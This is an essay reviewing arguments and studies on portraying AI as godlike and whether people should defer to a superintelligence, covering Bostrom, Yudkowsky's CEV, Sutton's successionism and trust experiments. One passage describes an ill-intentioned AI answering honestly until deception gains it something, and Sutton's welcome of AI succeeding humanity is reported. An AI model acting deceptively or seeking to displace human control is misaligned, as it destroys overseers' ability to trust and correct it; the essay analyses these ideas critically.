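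O'Sullivan's best evidence is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Staff whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and he was soon back in charge. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside talk of superintelligence when it conflicts with money. If he is right, describing AI as godlike served mainly to justify what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. But the threat to resign would also make sense if some of the staff sincerely thought Altman was the best person to build a safe superintelligence.

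O'Sullivan has less evidence that describing AI in religious terms displaces work on present harms. He points to President Biden's executive order on AI, a British taskforce on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act, all of which deal partly with the dangers of future systems. But he acknowledges that the order mentions civil rights and labour, and the EU law tries to regulate present harms. Adding rules about future systems doesn't necessarily weaken the rules about existing ones. To show displacement, he would need an example of a budget or bill on present harms that shrank because of concern about future systems.

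He also concedes that Bostrom organized scattered fears into a rigorous framework, and that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control that later informed policy. He complains that forecasters have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That complaint is weaker now than when he published it in December 2025, eleven months before Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

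Other critics treat the resemblance to religion as a reason to doubt the forecasts. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses risk, cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about AI and human extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". But a forecast can resemble a religious story and still be correct. People described nuclear war as Armageddon during the Cold War, when the warheads that could cause it existed. The religion scholar Randall Reed, whom Singler quotes, agrees that people have cast AI as a god for cultural reasons but adds that a superintelligence might actually acquire godlike power. Singler replies that such scenarios are also products of an apocalyptic culture. Both could be right, since people who expect the end of the world may be quick to notice real dangers as well as to imagine false ones.

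The resemblance is a reason to put less weight on a believer's confidence. Epstein thinks people turn to these stories because they fear death and want to feel in control of their lives. If someone expects a digital afterlife because they fear death, their expectation is poor evidence that there will be one. Critics still have to answer any arguments that person makes about computers and brains.

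### Does talk of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items warning that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Others read about AI's existing harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not in tone.

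In both experiments that used a five-point scale, people who read about catastrophe became more likely to think that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they rated AI as somewhat more capable of causing those harms.

One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about catastrophe expected immediate harms to matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment repeated the question with 4,800 people and found no such effect. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

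This is good evidence against the idea that worry is a fixed quantity, so that fear of extinction leaves less of it for everything else. It bears less on O'Sullivan's complaint, which is mostly about governments and funders. People can worry about both extinction and biased software, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one of them has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation as open questions. The experiments varied the danger in the headlines, not whether the headlines described AI as a god, so they can't separate the effect of a religious description from that of a frightening forecast. They also didn't measure what participants wanted alignment to achieve.

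### Religious opposition

Describing AI as godlike has given some religious believers a reason to oppose the technology rather than revere it. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), written by two Vatican departments, warns that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry. It says AI may tempt people more than older idols did, because the idols of the Psalms "have mouths but do not speak", whereas AI at least seems to speak. It adds that anyone who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since people make AI and train it on human material.

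The same text says that the risk AI might pose to human survival "demands serious attention", although it treats misuse by malicious people as more pressing. The Vatican can therefore reject the description of AI as a god without dismissing the forecast that AI could be extremely dangerous. It wants people to use AI "only as a tool to complement human intelligence". A more capable AI probably wouldn't change that goal, because the Vatican bases it on its beliefs about God and human beings, and the AI would still be something people had made.

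Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in May 2026 in an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pope's encyclical injects religion into AI debate* (2026), Leo uses the Tower of Babel to warn against efforts that sacrifice human dignity for efficiency and try to reach heaven without God's blessing. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advised him on the letter, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that "a new priesthood has emerged in Silicon Valley".

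Some people in Silicon Valley might not object to that description. Creative Good (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report in which the head of an AI company said that people in San Francisco were "matter-of-factly" talking about building "a machine God". Others at A.G.I. House, a mansion that hosts meetings for AI enthusiasts, expected the encyclical to have little effect on the industry. TORCH, a humanities research centre at Oxford, has published a similar judgement of the Vatican's warnings. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges* reports that the Vatican has held private talks with technologists since 2016, so lack of contact isn't the reason.

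Churches may have more influence over their own members. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), an October article for *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church of about 150 people in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson told his congregation that "AI wants to be God" and linked AI to the end times in the Book of Revelation. He said that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy. Higgins considers such preaching a political risk for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

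Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that secular warnings of extinction have struggled to start a lasting movement. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. A pastor has some advantages over a campaign group, because the congregation already believes the biblical story and meets every week. But a listener who thinks Revelation foretold AI might also conclude that trying to stop it is pointless.

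Other believers want to influence how AI develops. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, joined people of several faiths at the Vatican in October 2025 to sign a statement of five ethical principles for AI. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) welcomes AI's "transformational opportunities" but argues that people must shape AI before it shapes them.

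Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* quotes a different statement, in which people of faith support rapidly developing powerful AI tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems. They oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" and ask governments to set guardrails that prevent them. If governments did so, developers would not need to align a godlike AI.

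## The argument that a godlike AI deserves deference

Religious believers often obey God partly because they think God knows better than they do what is good for them. The same reasoning can support obeying a superintelligent AI, whether or not anyone calls it a god:

1. A superintelligence would judge better than people do, including about what is valuable.
2. People should defer to better judges.
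3. Alignment should therefore produce an AI that is fit for people to defer to.

Deferring to someone can mean believing what they say or letting them decide. A patient defers in the first way by accepting a diagnosis, and in both ways by also telling the surgeon to do whatever seems best. Designs based on this argument differ in which kind of deference they require.

### Bostrom's principle

Bostrom combines the first two premises in his 2014 book, calling the result the "principle of epistemic deference" ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarizes it this way: a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. Bostrom claims only that the AI's beliefs are probably better on most topics. He makes an exception for subjects on which people have good reason to think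 they know more, such as what they are thinking at a given moment.

Bostrom applies the principle to values as well as facts, because he doubts that people could choose a superintelligence's goals well by themselves. He cites a survey of philosophers in which 26% leaned towards deontology (roughly, following moral rules), 24% towards consequentialism (judging acts by their results) and 18% towards virtue ethics. No theory had a majority, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier generations accepted slavery and burned cats for entertainment, and the present one has probably made mistakes just as serious. If engineers built today's convictions into a machine powerful enough to determine the future, those mistakes might last forever. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes both this danger and the opposite one, that values left free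 to change could drift until nobody today would recognize them as moral.

Bostrom's solution is indirect normativity, which means specifying how an AI should find out what is good instead of telling it what is good. The programmers would have to choose the right question for the AI to answer, but would not need to know the answer themselves. He discusses two main candidates for that question.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

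In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions. He introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

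The proposal, usually shortened to CEV, does something similar for everyone alive:

1. The AI models people in enough detail to predict how their wishes would change.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more and thought for longer.
3. It discounts wishes that they would disown. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would later be horrified. The killing is then no part of his volition.
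4. It predicts how these better-informed people would influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone.
5. It measures how far the resulting wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about.
6. It acts where people's wishes agree and it can predict them reliably. Elsewhere it leaves the choice open, and if the whole calculation proves too chaotic, it calls a programmer or shuts down.
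7. It asks whether humanity would want to keep this procedure at all. People's extrapolated wishes could replace it with a different AI, a legislature or nothing.

Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the fifth step within two days of writing it, because a rule that requires broad agreement can block improvements to the rule itself. He presented the whole scheme as provisional and did not explain how to program it.

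Yudkowsky defends including everyone by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them to consult the considered wishes of all humanity rather than trust their present opinions, and he thinks he should do the same. But he admits that the method could go badly wrong. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after the improvements, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Bostrom adds that animals and conscious machines could lose out because they might have no vote.

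CEV would give a machine enormous power to act, but Yudkowsky does not want people to adopt its opinions. He writes that it would have no moral authority "unless one is foolish enough to regard it as a god", and that he would feel no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no.

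Yudkowsky expected the machine to be strong enough to "tear apart a god like tinfoil", but he insisted that it was not a god. He argued for such an ambitious design because he expected the machine to be this powerful and feared locking in the programmers' mistakes, and his argument did not rely on the religious description.

### The moral rightness proposal

Bostrom's other candidate is to give the AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right, rather than what humans wish. The AI would use its superior intelligence to discover what is right. If it concluded that there are no moral truths, it could fall back on CEV or shut itself down. The programmers would not have to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough. The proposal would also protect against the possibility that humanity's considered wishes are immoral.

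This design involves more deference than the other, and Bostrom's own example shows how dangerous it could be. Suppose the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the AI might turn everything within reach, including people, into machinery that has pleasant experiences. A milder version would let the AI follow humanity's wishes as long as it did nothing morally impermissible. But if morality permits only the best action, that version could have the same result.

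Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the AI have the other hundred billion or so galaxies. He is therefore unwilling to defer completely, even when he assumes that the AI is right about morality. In *Superintelligence 24*, written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2015) asked whether an objective morality would be relevant at all if people did not care about it. Someone who answers no has a reason to prefer CEV, which starts from what people care about.

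### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky was once much more willing to trust a superintelligence. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors". In *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999), a message to a mailing list, he said he wanted to serve "the ultimate good" and quoted a passage that called the singularity "the Apotheosis", a word for becoming a god. In another message, *Re: purpose of AIs*, he accepted that nobody could know what a smarter AI would do, but thought it "probably better than sticking with human minds".

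Yudkowsky once believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is worth doing and then do it. He argued that either some goals have value or none do. If none do, nothing is lost by acting as though some did, so an AI can safely begin by looking for the valuable ones. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) objected that this leaves out a third possibility, that a goal can have value for one person and for nobody else. If so, a machine could search forever for an objectively valuable goal and overlook everything that matters to people.

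By 2004, Yudkowsky was calling his earlier view "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder". At sixteen, he recalled, he had thought he only needed to build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, at first he considered designing an AI to be friendly only as a contingency plan. Because the plan did not require him to give up his theory of morality, he could start to question the theory. *Creating Friendly AI*, his 2001 book-length design, came out of this period, and CEV followed three years later.

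When Yudkowsky believed that a self-improving AI's intelligence would make it good, his goal was to build one as soon as possible. After he stopped believing this, his goal was to make the AI good deliberately and leave room for the programmers' errors. He expected such an AI to become far more powerful than humanity throughout, so that forecast can't explain why his goal changed. His rejection of the deference argument's first premise, as applied to values, can explain it.

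His religious vocabulary faded over the same years, so it may also have had some influence, and much of the evidence is his own recollection. But he says he started on the new approach by asking what would happen if the programmers failed to get it right on the first try, a question that has nothing to do with gods.

### Welcoming a successor

Some prominent people still look forward to AI taking over from humanity. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a machine through rewards), calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" in the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*. He wants people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

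In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed today's humans. He gave four reasons: no government or organization can decide for all humanity how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

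A person could accept every step and still regard the result as a tragedy. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He thinks the universe is moving from things that reproduce without understanding how they work, such as animals, to things that intelligent beings design. He considers the current state of the world "pretty bad" and humanity's record far from perfect, and says people can choose whether to be horrified by AIs or to say that "they are our offspring and we should be proud of them". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good" for the world. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* suggests that helping to start up a digital superintelligence might be the meaning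 of life.

Patel accepted Sutton's four steps but argued that kinship alone does not justify handing over power. Nazis were human too, he said, and nobody would feel comfortable about a future generation of them. He suggested that people raise AIs as good parents raise children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but not planning their whole lives. Sutton replied, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" and added that any change should be voluntary.

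Both replies create problems for his position. If there are no correct values, an AI can't deserve deference for knowing them better than people do, and it is hard to see by what standard its arrival would be entirely good. If succession is inevitable, it will also happen to people who do not volunteer for it. Sutton's argument seems to rest more on modesty about humanity's place in the universe than on confidence in AI's judgement, but it leads to a similar goal, since people would give up trying to control what comes next.

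### Whether anyone can be a moral expert

Much moral disagreement depends on facts and reasoning, which an AI could be very good at. Before advising on prison sentences, for example, it could read every study of how a parent's imprisonment affects children and notice where a proposed policy contradicts itself. Yudkowsky expects that people's wishes would agree more if people knew more and thought faster. An AI could therefore be a better judge of many moral questions without special access to moral truth. A moral philosopher writing in Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) thinks current models' progress deserves recognition.

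The remaining disagreements are harder. One member of Grace's reading group observed that philosophers usually reject a moral theory when it leads to repugnant conclusions. That test relies on human intuitions, which evolution shaped. An AI without those intuitions might have no way to begin judging moral theories. If it had them and then rejected them, people could reasonably ask why its replacements were better.

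Moral expertise may still be possible. Most people now think that the abolitionists judged slavery better than their opponents did. But abolitionists won people over largely with arguments and testimony that others could understand. If an AI could do the same, people would see for themselves that it was right and would not need to defer to it. They would need to defer only when the AI couldn't make its reasons clear to them, which is also when its claim to expertise is hardest to assess.

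### How a novice can recognize an expert

Novices can use several kinds of evidence to decide which expert to trust, even though they lack the experts' knowledge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, signs of bias, and their track records. Track records are especially useful because someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would.

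Most of this evidence gets weaker as the gap in ability grows. A superintelligence might win an argument whichever side it took. The other experts would be either humans, who are novices by comparison, or similar AIs with similar faults.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines how far a track record could justify deference to an AI. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People must be able to judge such an authority's results, even if they do not understand its reasoning. Legislators can judge a central bank, for example, by checking whether inflation has met the target.

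Rost doubts that people could judge how good a superintelligence's decisions are. Its decisions might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without them. It could also foresee which measures people will use to judge it and influence those measures. People might look for better measures, but they would have to know how well each one captures what they value, and the AI might be the only one able to tell them.

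An AI's success in fields where people can check its answers, such as mathematics, does little to show that it deserves deference on questions they can't check. An AI with bad intentions has good reason to answer honestly until dishonesty would gain it something important. Years of good advice on everyday matters such as recipes and tax returns are therefore weak evidence of how it would act if it controlled an army.

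Someone who favours deference can reply that the evidence for trusting an AI should come from how engineers build and test it rather than from its answers. Yudkowsky's rule is to trust no part of a system until you have seen that part work better than you do. Rost distinguishes between an AI that people can't understand because they lack the tools to see inside it, which further research could fix, and one whose reasoning may be beyond human minds even when they can see all of it. Engineers who could inspect an AI's intentions might be able to trust it without following its reasoning, much as a patient can trust a surgeon. Nobody has yet shown that engineers can reliably inspect the intentions of a system much smarter than they are.

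### Good because the AI approves

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. The same question applies to an AI that people trust on questions of value.

If actions were good because the AI approved of them, the AI could never be morally wrong, and praising its moral wisdom would be empty. If it approved of torture, torture would be good. A member of Grace's reading group imagined a universe where the laws of physics happen to let people levitate if they torture others. He doubted that most believers in objective morality would call torture good there. An AI's approval, however powerful the AI, is no better a reason to call torture good than the levitation is.

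If the AI instead approves of actions because they are good, its approval is evidence of their goodness, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. A thermometer can be faulty, so people need a reason to trust it. The moral rightness proposal treats the AI's judgment as this kind of evidence, so it faces the novice's problem again.

CEV avoids part of the difficulty. The AI's task is to predict what people would want if they were better informed, and Yudkowsky says it has to ask them because their sense of right and wrong "isn't recorded anywhere else". But people can still ask whether those things would be good, and Yudkowsky leaves room for that question by reserving the right to disagree with the result.

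### A perfectly wise ruler whom nobody chose

Imagine that an AI governs a country. It always makes the best decision about taxes, hospitals and schools, and it is kind to everyone. Nobody chose it and nobody can remove it.

Many political philosophers would still object, and Rost collects their reasons. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best has a right to rule. A doctor may know what you should eat, but that gives the doctor no right to control what you eat. Philip Pettit thinks that people are unfree if anyone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. On his view, people ruled by a benevolent AI would still be unfree. Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians on the grounds that no group of people has the necessary knowledge and virtue. A superintelligence might have both, so Dahl's objection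 could fail while the other two stand.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court separated expertise from authority in *State v. Loomis* (2016) when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but not to let it determine a sentence. This works only if judges can tell when to disagree with the program, which would be much harder if the program were far more intelligent than they are.

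Rost thinks better institutions could limit what a superintelligent authority is allowed to decide and keep the rest of government working if that authority failed. But even with these institutions, citizens may be unable to understand the reasons for its decisions and would have no effective way to contest its power. Better alignment would not solve either problem, because Rost already assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

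People who judge governments only by their results will not be persuaded. Rost considers their argument the strongest case for rule by AI, and answers that citizens would still need some way to notice if the results turned bad. But the imaginary ruler's results never turn bad, so Rost's answer shows only that real citizens could not be sure they had such a ruler. That is a serious practical objection, but it does not prove that a perfect ruler would lack the right to govern.

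Defenders of deference can also argue that a wise AI would care about people's autonomy. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky recalls that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. In 2004, he hoped for a few background rules that anyone could learn, rather than an AI that managed the details of people's lives, and he expected direct voting to take over once people had grown wise enough. These limits would make life under the AI more pleasant, but people's freedom would depend on the AI's permission until they could vote it out.

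Sutton points out that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. He is right, but this seems a better reason to increase their influence than to give up on it. Yudkowsky has a stronger reply, that even handing humanity's future to an external god would be better than dying. Its strength depends on how likely people are to die otherwise, and it doesn't require any theory of who deserves to rule.

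### When deferring pays

Even if an AI knows more than you do and nobody objects to its authority, you may not know whether it means well. Suppose you have to either follow the AI or ignore it. On your own, you make the right decision 70% of the time. A well-meaning AI is right 95% of the time, and an ill-meaning one is wrong whenever it matters.

Let *p* be the chance that the AI means harm. If you defer, you will be right only if the AI means well and gets the answer right, which has a probability of 0.95 × (1 − *p*). This is higher than 0.70 only if *p* is below about 26%, so deferring makes sense if you think *p* is 10% but not if you think it is 40%.

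This treats every mistake as equally bad. But an ill-meaning AI can choose which mistake you make, and may choose one you would never have made alone. If an honest mistake, yours or the AI's, does 1 unit of harm and a betrayal does *L* units, then deciding for yourself has an expected harm of 0.30, and deferring has an expected harm of 0.05 × (1 − *p*) + *L* × *p*. Deferring is better only if *p* is less than 0.25 ÷ (*L* − 0.05).

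| Harm from a betrayal, compared with an honest mistake | Highest acceptable chance of ill intent, if a well-meaning AI is right 95% of the time | The same, if a well-meaning AI is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 26% | 30% |
| 10 times as bad | 2.5% | 3% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.025% | 0.03% |

The last column describes an AI that never makes an honest mistake, which is about as close to omniscience as the example allows. Eliminating honest mistakes raises the threshold only slightly, while making betrayal ten times as harmful lowers it by about nine-tenths. Doubts about the AI's intentions therefore matter much more to someone deciding whether to defer than the difference between a very good adviser and a perfect one.

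Defenders of deference can fairly reply that human mistakes may be catastrophic too. Bostrom, for example, worries about fixing the wrong values in place forever. If your mistakes and a well-meaning AI's mistakes would both be as harmful as a betrayal, the threshold goes back up to 26%. It is higher still on questions that people nearly always get wrong. Still assuming equal harm, if you were right only 10% of the time, you should defer unless the chance of ill intent was above about 89%.

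People also have options between following the AI and ignoring it. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, respond to the worry that relying on AI will weaken people's practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis. They propose a principle of "epistemic heed", under which people should use their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superintelligence whenever they can.

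The same figures show how useful that could be. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, you and the AI make mistakes independently, and there is a 20% chance that the AI is ill-meaning. If you always defer, you will be right 76% of the time. If you instead form your own view first and investigate whenever the AI disagrees, you will have to investigate about 40% of decisions. If those investigations always find the truth, you will be right about 93% of the time, nearly as often as if you knew the AI meant well. Most of that advantage would disappear if you asked the AI first and let it talk you into its answer, or if people had no way to investigate the question.

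## Do people who see AI as godlike trust it more?

Critics of describing AI as godlike predict that it makes people defer to AI, but researchers have mostly measured trust and adoption. Trusting an AI means expecting it to be accurate, safe or well-meaning, and adopting it means being willing to use it. Deferring to it means accepting its judgment over your own, which is easiest to see when you and the AI disagree. A driver who trusts a navigation app and uses it every day isn't deferring to it when it suggests the road she would have taken anyway.

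### What Americans compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they collected 11,790 valid answers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The most popular were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each.

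Only 141 people, or about 1%, compared AI to a god. Most of the published examples are about knowledge, as in "AI is like a God because It knows everything." But one person in this group expected AI to make logical decisions without the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair. Another considered AI's godlike intelligence the biggest threat to human existence apart from nuclear proliferation.

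Comparisons of AI to a god became more common during the study. The correlation between their frequency and time was 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise. But this trend depends on about a dozen people a month. The share of participants who were white also fell from 74% in the first month to 61% in April 2024, and people of colour were more likely to make the comparison, so some of the rise may reflect who took part.

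After giving a metaphor for AI, participants rated how much they agreed that AI would produce accurate output, benefit most people and be safe to use. Cheng and colleagues averaged these answers into a trust score. Their adoption score was the average of people's willingness to rely on AI's information, depend on its decisions, share information about themselves with it, let it use their data and tell it their feelings. Depending on an AI's decisions is close to deference, but the adoption score combines it with other behaviors, such as sharing data.

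People who compared AI to a god scored 0.16 points higher on trust and 0.40 points higher on adoption. The trust scale ran from 1 to 5 and the adoption scale from 1 to 7, and the differences appear to be in those units. The figures adjust for age, gender, race, use of AI, the date, and how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. They may understate the full difference, because warmth and competence are part of what some people mean by a god.

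People who called AI a thief differed more, and in the other direction, scoring 0.60 points lower on trust and 0.69 points lower on adoption. People who compared AI to a genie, wizard or fortune-teller trusted it about as much as others did and were slightly less willing to adopt it, so supernatural power alone doesn't seem to make AI attractive.

Demographics, the date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI, and all 20 metaphors together added only 3%, so the metaphor someone chose is a weak guide to how much they trust AI. But a metaphor that 1% of people use can't explain much variation in a whole population, even if it matters a good deal to those who use it.

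The study also doesn't show whether the metaphor or the trust came first. Someone who has had good experiences with a chatbot may trust it and therefore choose a flattering comparison. Participants also had to think of a metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, which may have influenced their answers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they also suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate metaphor for AI than "genie" or "god", and ask designers to consider how their figurative language affects users. Their data can't show whether following that advice would change anyone's trust.

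### Finding AI magical

A person can be in awe of AI without thinking that it has good judgement. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it, meaning more inclined to use it. Most people they surveyed beforehand had guessed the opposite, and all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

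In one study, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test about AI. They then rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, including designing a business plan and coming up with a funny story. On a seven-point scale, people who got ten more questions right leaned about one point further towards the human. People who scored lower also found AI more magical. This perception accounted statistically for roughly 10% to 30% of the difference in preference, so it was probably only part of the reason.

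The next study gave 1,000 people a 17-question test and asked whether AI inspired awe in them, for example whether they felt they were witnessing "something grand". It also asked whether AI could do seven tasks, such as composing a song and piloting a plane, and whether they feared its effect on humanity. Compared with people who got five more answers right, those with the lower score:

- found AI more magical and awe-inspiring, by about 0.7 points on seven-point scales;
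- were slightly more receptive to it, by about 0.2 points;
- rated it less capable, by about 0.35 points;
- feared it more, by about 0.45 points.

People who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, and this link was stronger after adjusting for capability and fear. A follow-up to another of the studies found that people who knew less also considered AI less ethical.

The participants who knew less about AI were more open to using it, even though they thought less of its abilities and ethics. If awe explains their openness, they felt it without believing that AI has superior judgement, which is the belief that the philosophical case for deference depends on. Evidence that AI makes mistakes might not put such people off, since they already doubt its abilities, but learning how it works might.

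This interpretation has some weaknesses. The capability questions asked whether AI could do a task at all, not whether its judgement is better than a person's. Tully and colleagues also measured what people knew rather than teaching some of them about AI, so another difference between the groups could be responsible. In a study of 401 people, they adjusted for general knowledge, gender, desire for independence and readiness to adopt technology, and those who knew less about AI still reported using it more over the previous six months. People who find AI magical also don't necessarily think of it as a god, just as audiences can enjoy conjuring tricks without believing the conjuror has powers.

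The final study randomly assigned 1,006 consumers to judge either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or related tasks that don't, such as checking facts. People who knew less about AI were keener than others to have it write the editorial, but less keen to have it check the facts. Moral and political decisions seem more like writing the editorial, so awe may have the most influence on the decisions where critics worry about it most.

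### Thinking about gods

People may also associate AI with gods without saying so. In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) asked 76 psychology students at a French university about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. They adapted the questions from a scale of attitudes towards God, such as whether students could trust each one to protect and take care of them. The students' answers about AI and robots resembled their answers about gods, while their answers about humans were similar to those about animals.

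In a second experiment, people had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Just before each string, the researchers showed them a word masked so that it was hard to notice consciously. When the masked word referred to a god, an AI or a robot, people recognized religious words faster than neutral ones.

This suggests that the ideas are linked, but it doesn't show that people who see AI as godlike trust it more. Students who trusted neither gods nor robots to look after them would also have given similar answers about both. All the students in the first experiment rated their knowledge of AI near the bottom of the scale, and they took part before ChatGPT existed. People who now use a chatbot every day may think of it differently.

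Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, studied the effect of thinking about God rather than of seeing AI as godlike. They reported that in experiments with 2,462 people, thinking about God made participants more willing to consider AI's recommendations about things like food, mutual funds and dental procedures. They found a similar pattern in data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisors, programs that give financial advice.

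In the researchers' explanation, thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible and makes human advice less appealing. They also tested whether AI benefits because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for that. Even if their main result is right, it is weak evidence about the effect of calling AI godlike, because participants thought about God rather than about AI as a god, and the proposed explanation concerns their opinion of humans.

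The result may not be right, however. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five online experiments, but not the other three, following the original procedures closely. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four, where 0 means no relationship. Overall, Moore and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero, and they concluded that the evidence is "less compelling than the original paper purported".

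Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, argue that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions meant to make them think about God, and on their existing attitudes towards AI. The first point is reasonable, since an instruction that people ignore can't affect them. But analysing only the participants who complied can mislead, because they may be more religious than the rest. A new experiment that specified these conditions in advance would be a fairer test. Without one, the failed replications should count for more than the original result.

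### Telling people that AI will surpass them

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested the effect of descriptions more directly by giving people different accounts of AI in several pilot experiments in Britain. In the first, with 331 people, one group read that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The other read that experts think AI could never become smart in the way humans are, at least for a very long time. In the second, the researchers told 374 people about an invented system called OmegaAI, which either identified a promising vaccine or produced biological nonsense.

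| Average rating | AI will not match humans | AI will surpass humans | OmegaAI fails | OmegaAI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| Dangerous (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 4.07 |
| Moral (1 to 7) | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 3.65 |
| Moral compared with a human (−3 to 3, where 0 is equal) | −1.65 | −1.16 | −1.60 | −0.76 |

People who read that AI would surpass humans trusted it more and also thought it more dangerous. Someone can expect a powerful AI to get its answers right and still fear what it might do. OmegaAI's success with the vaccine was associated with a much larger difference in trust and, if anything, a slightly weaker sense of danger. People may find a useful result more reassuring than a prediction of great intelligence.

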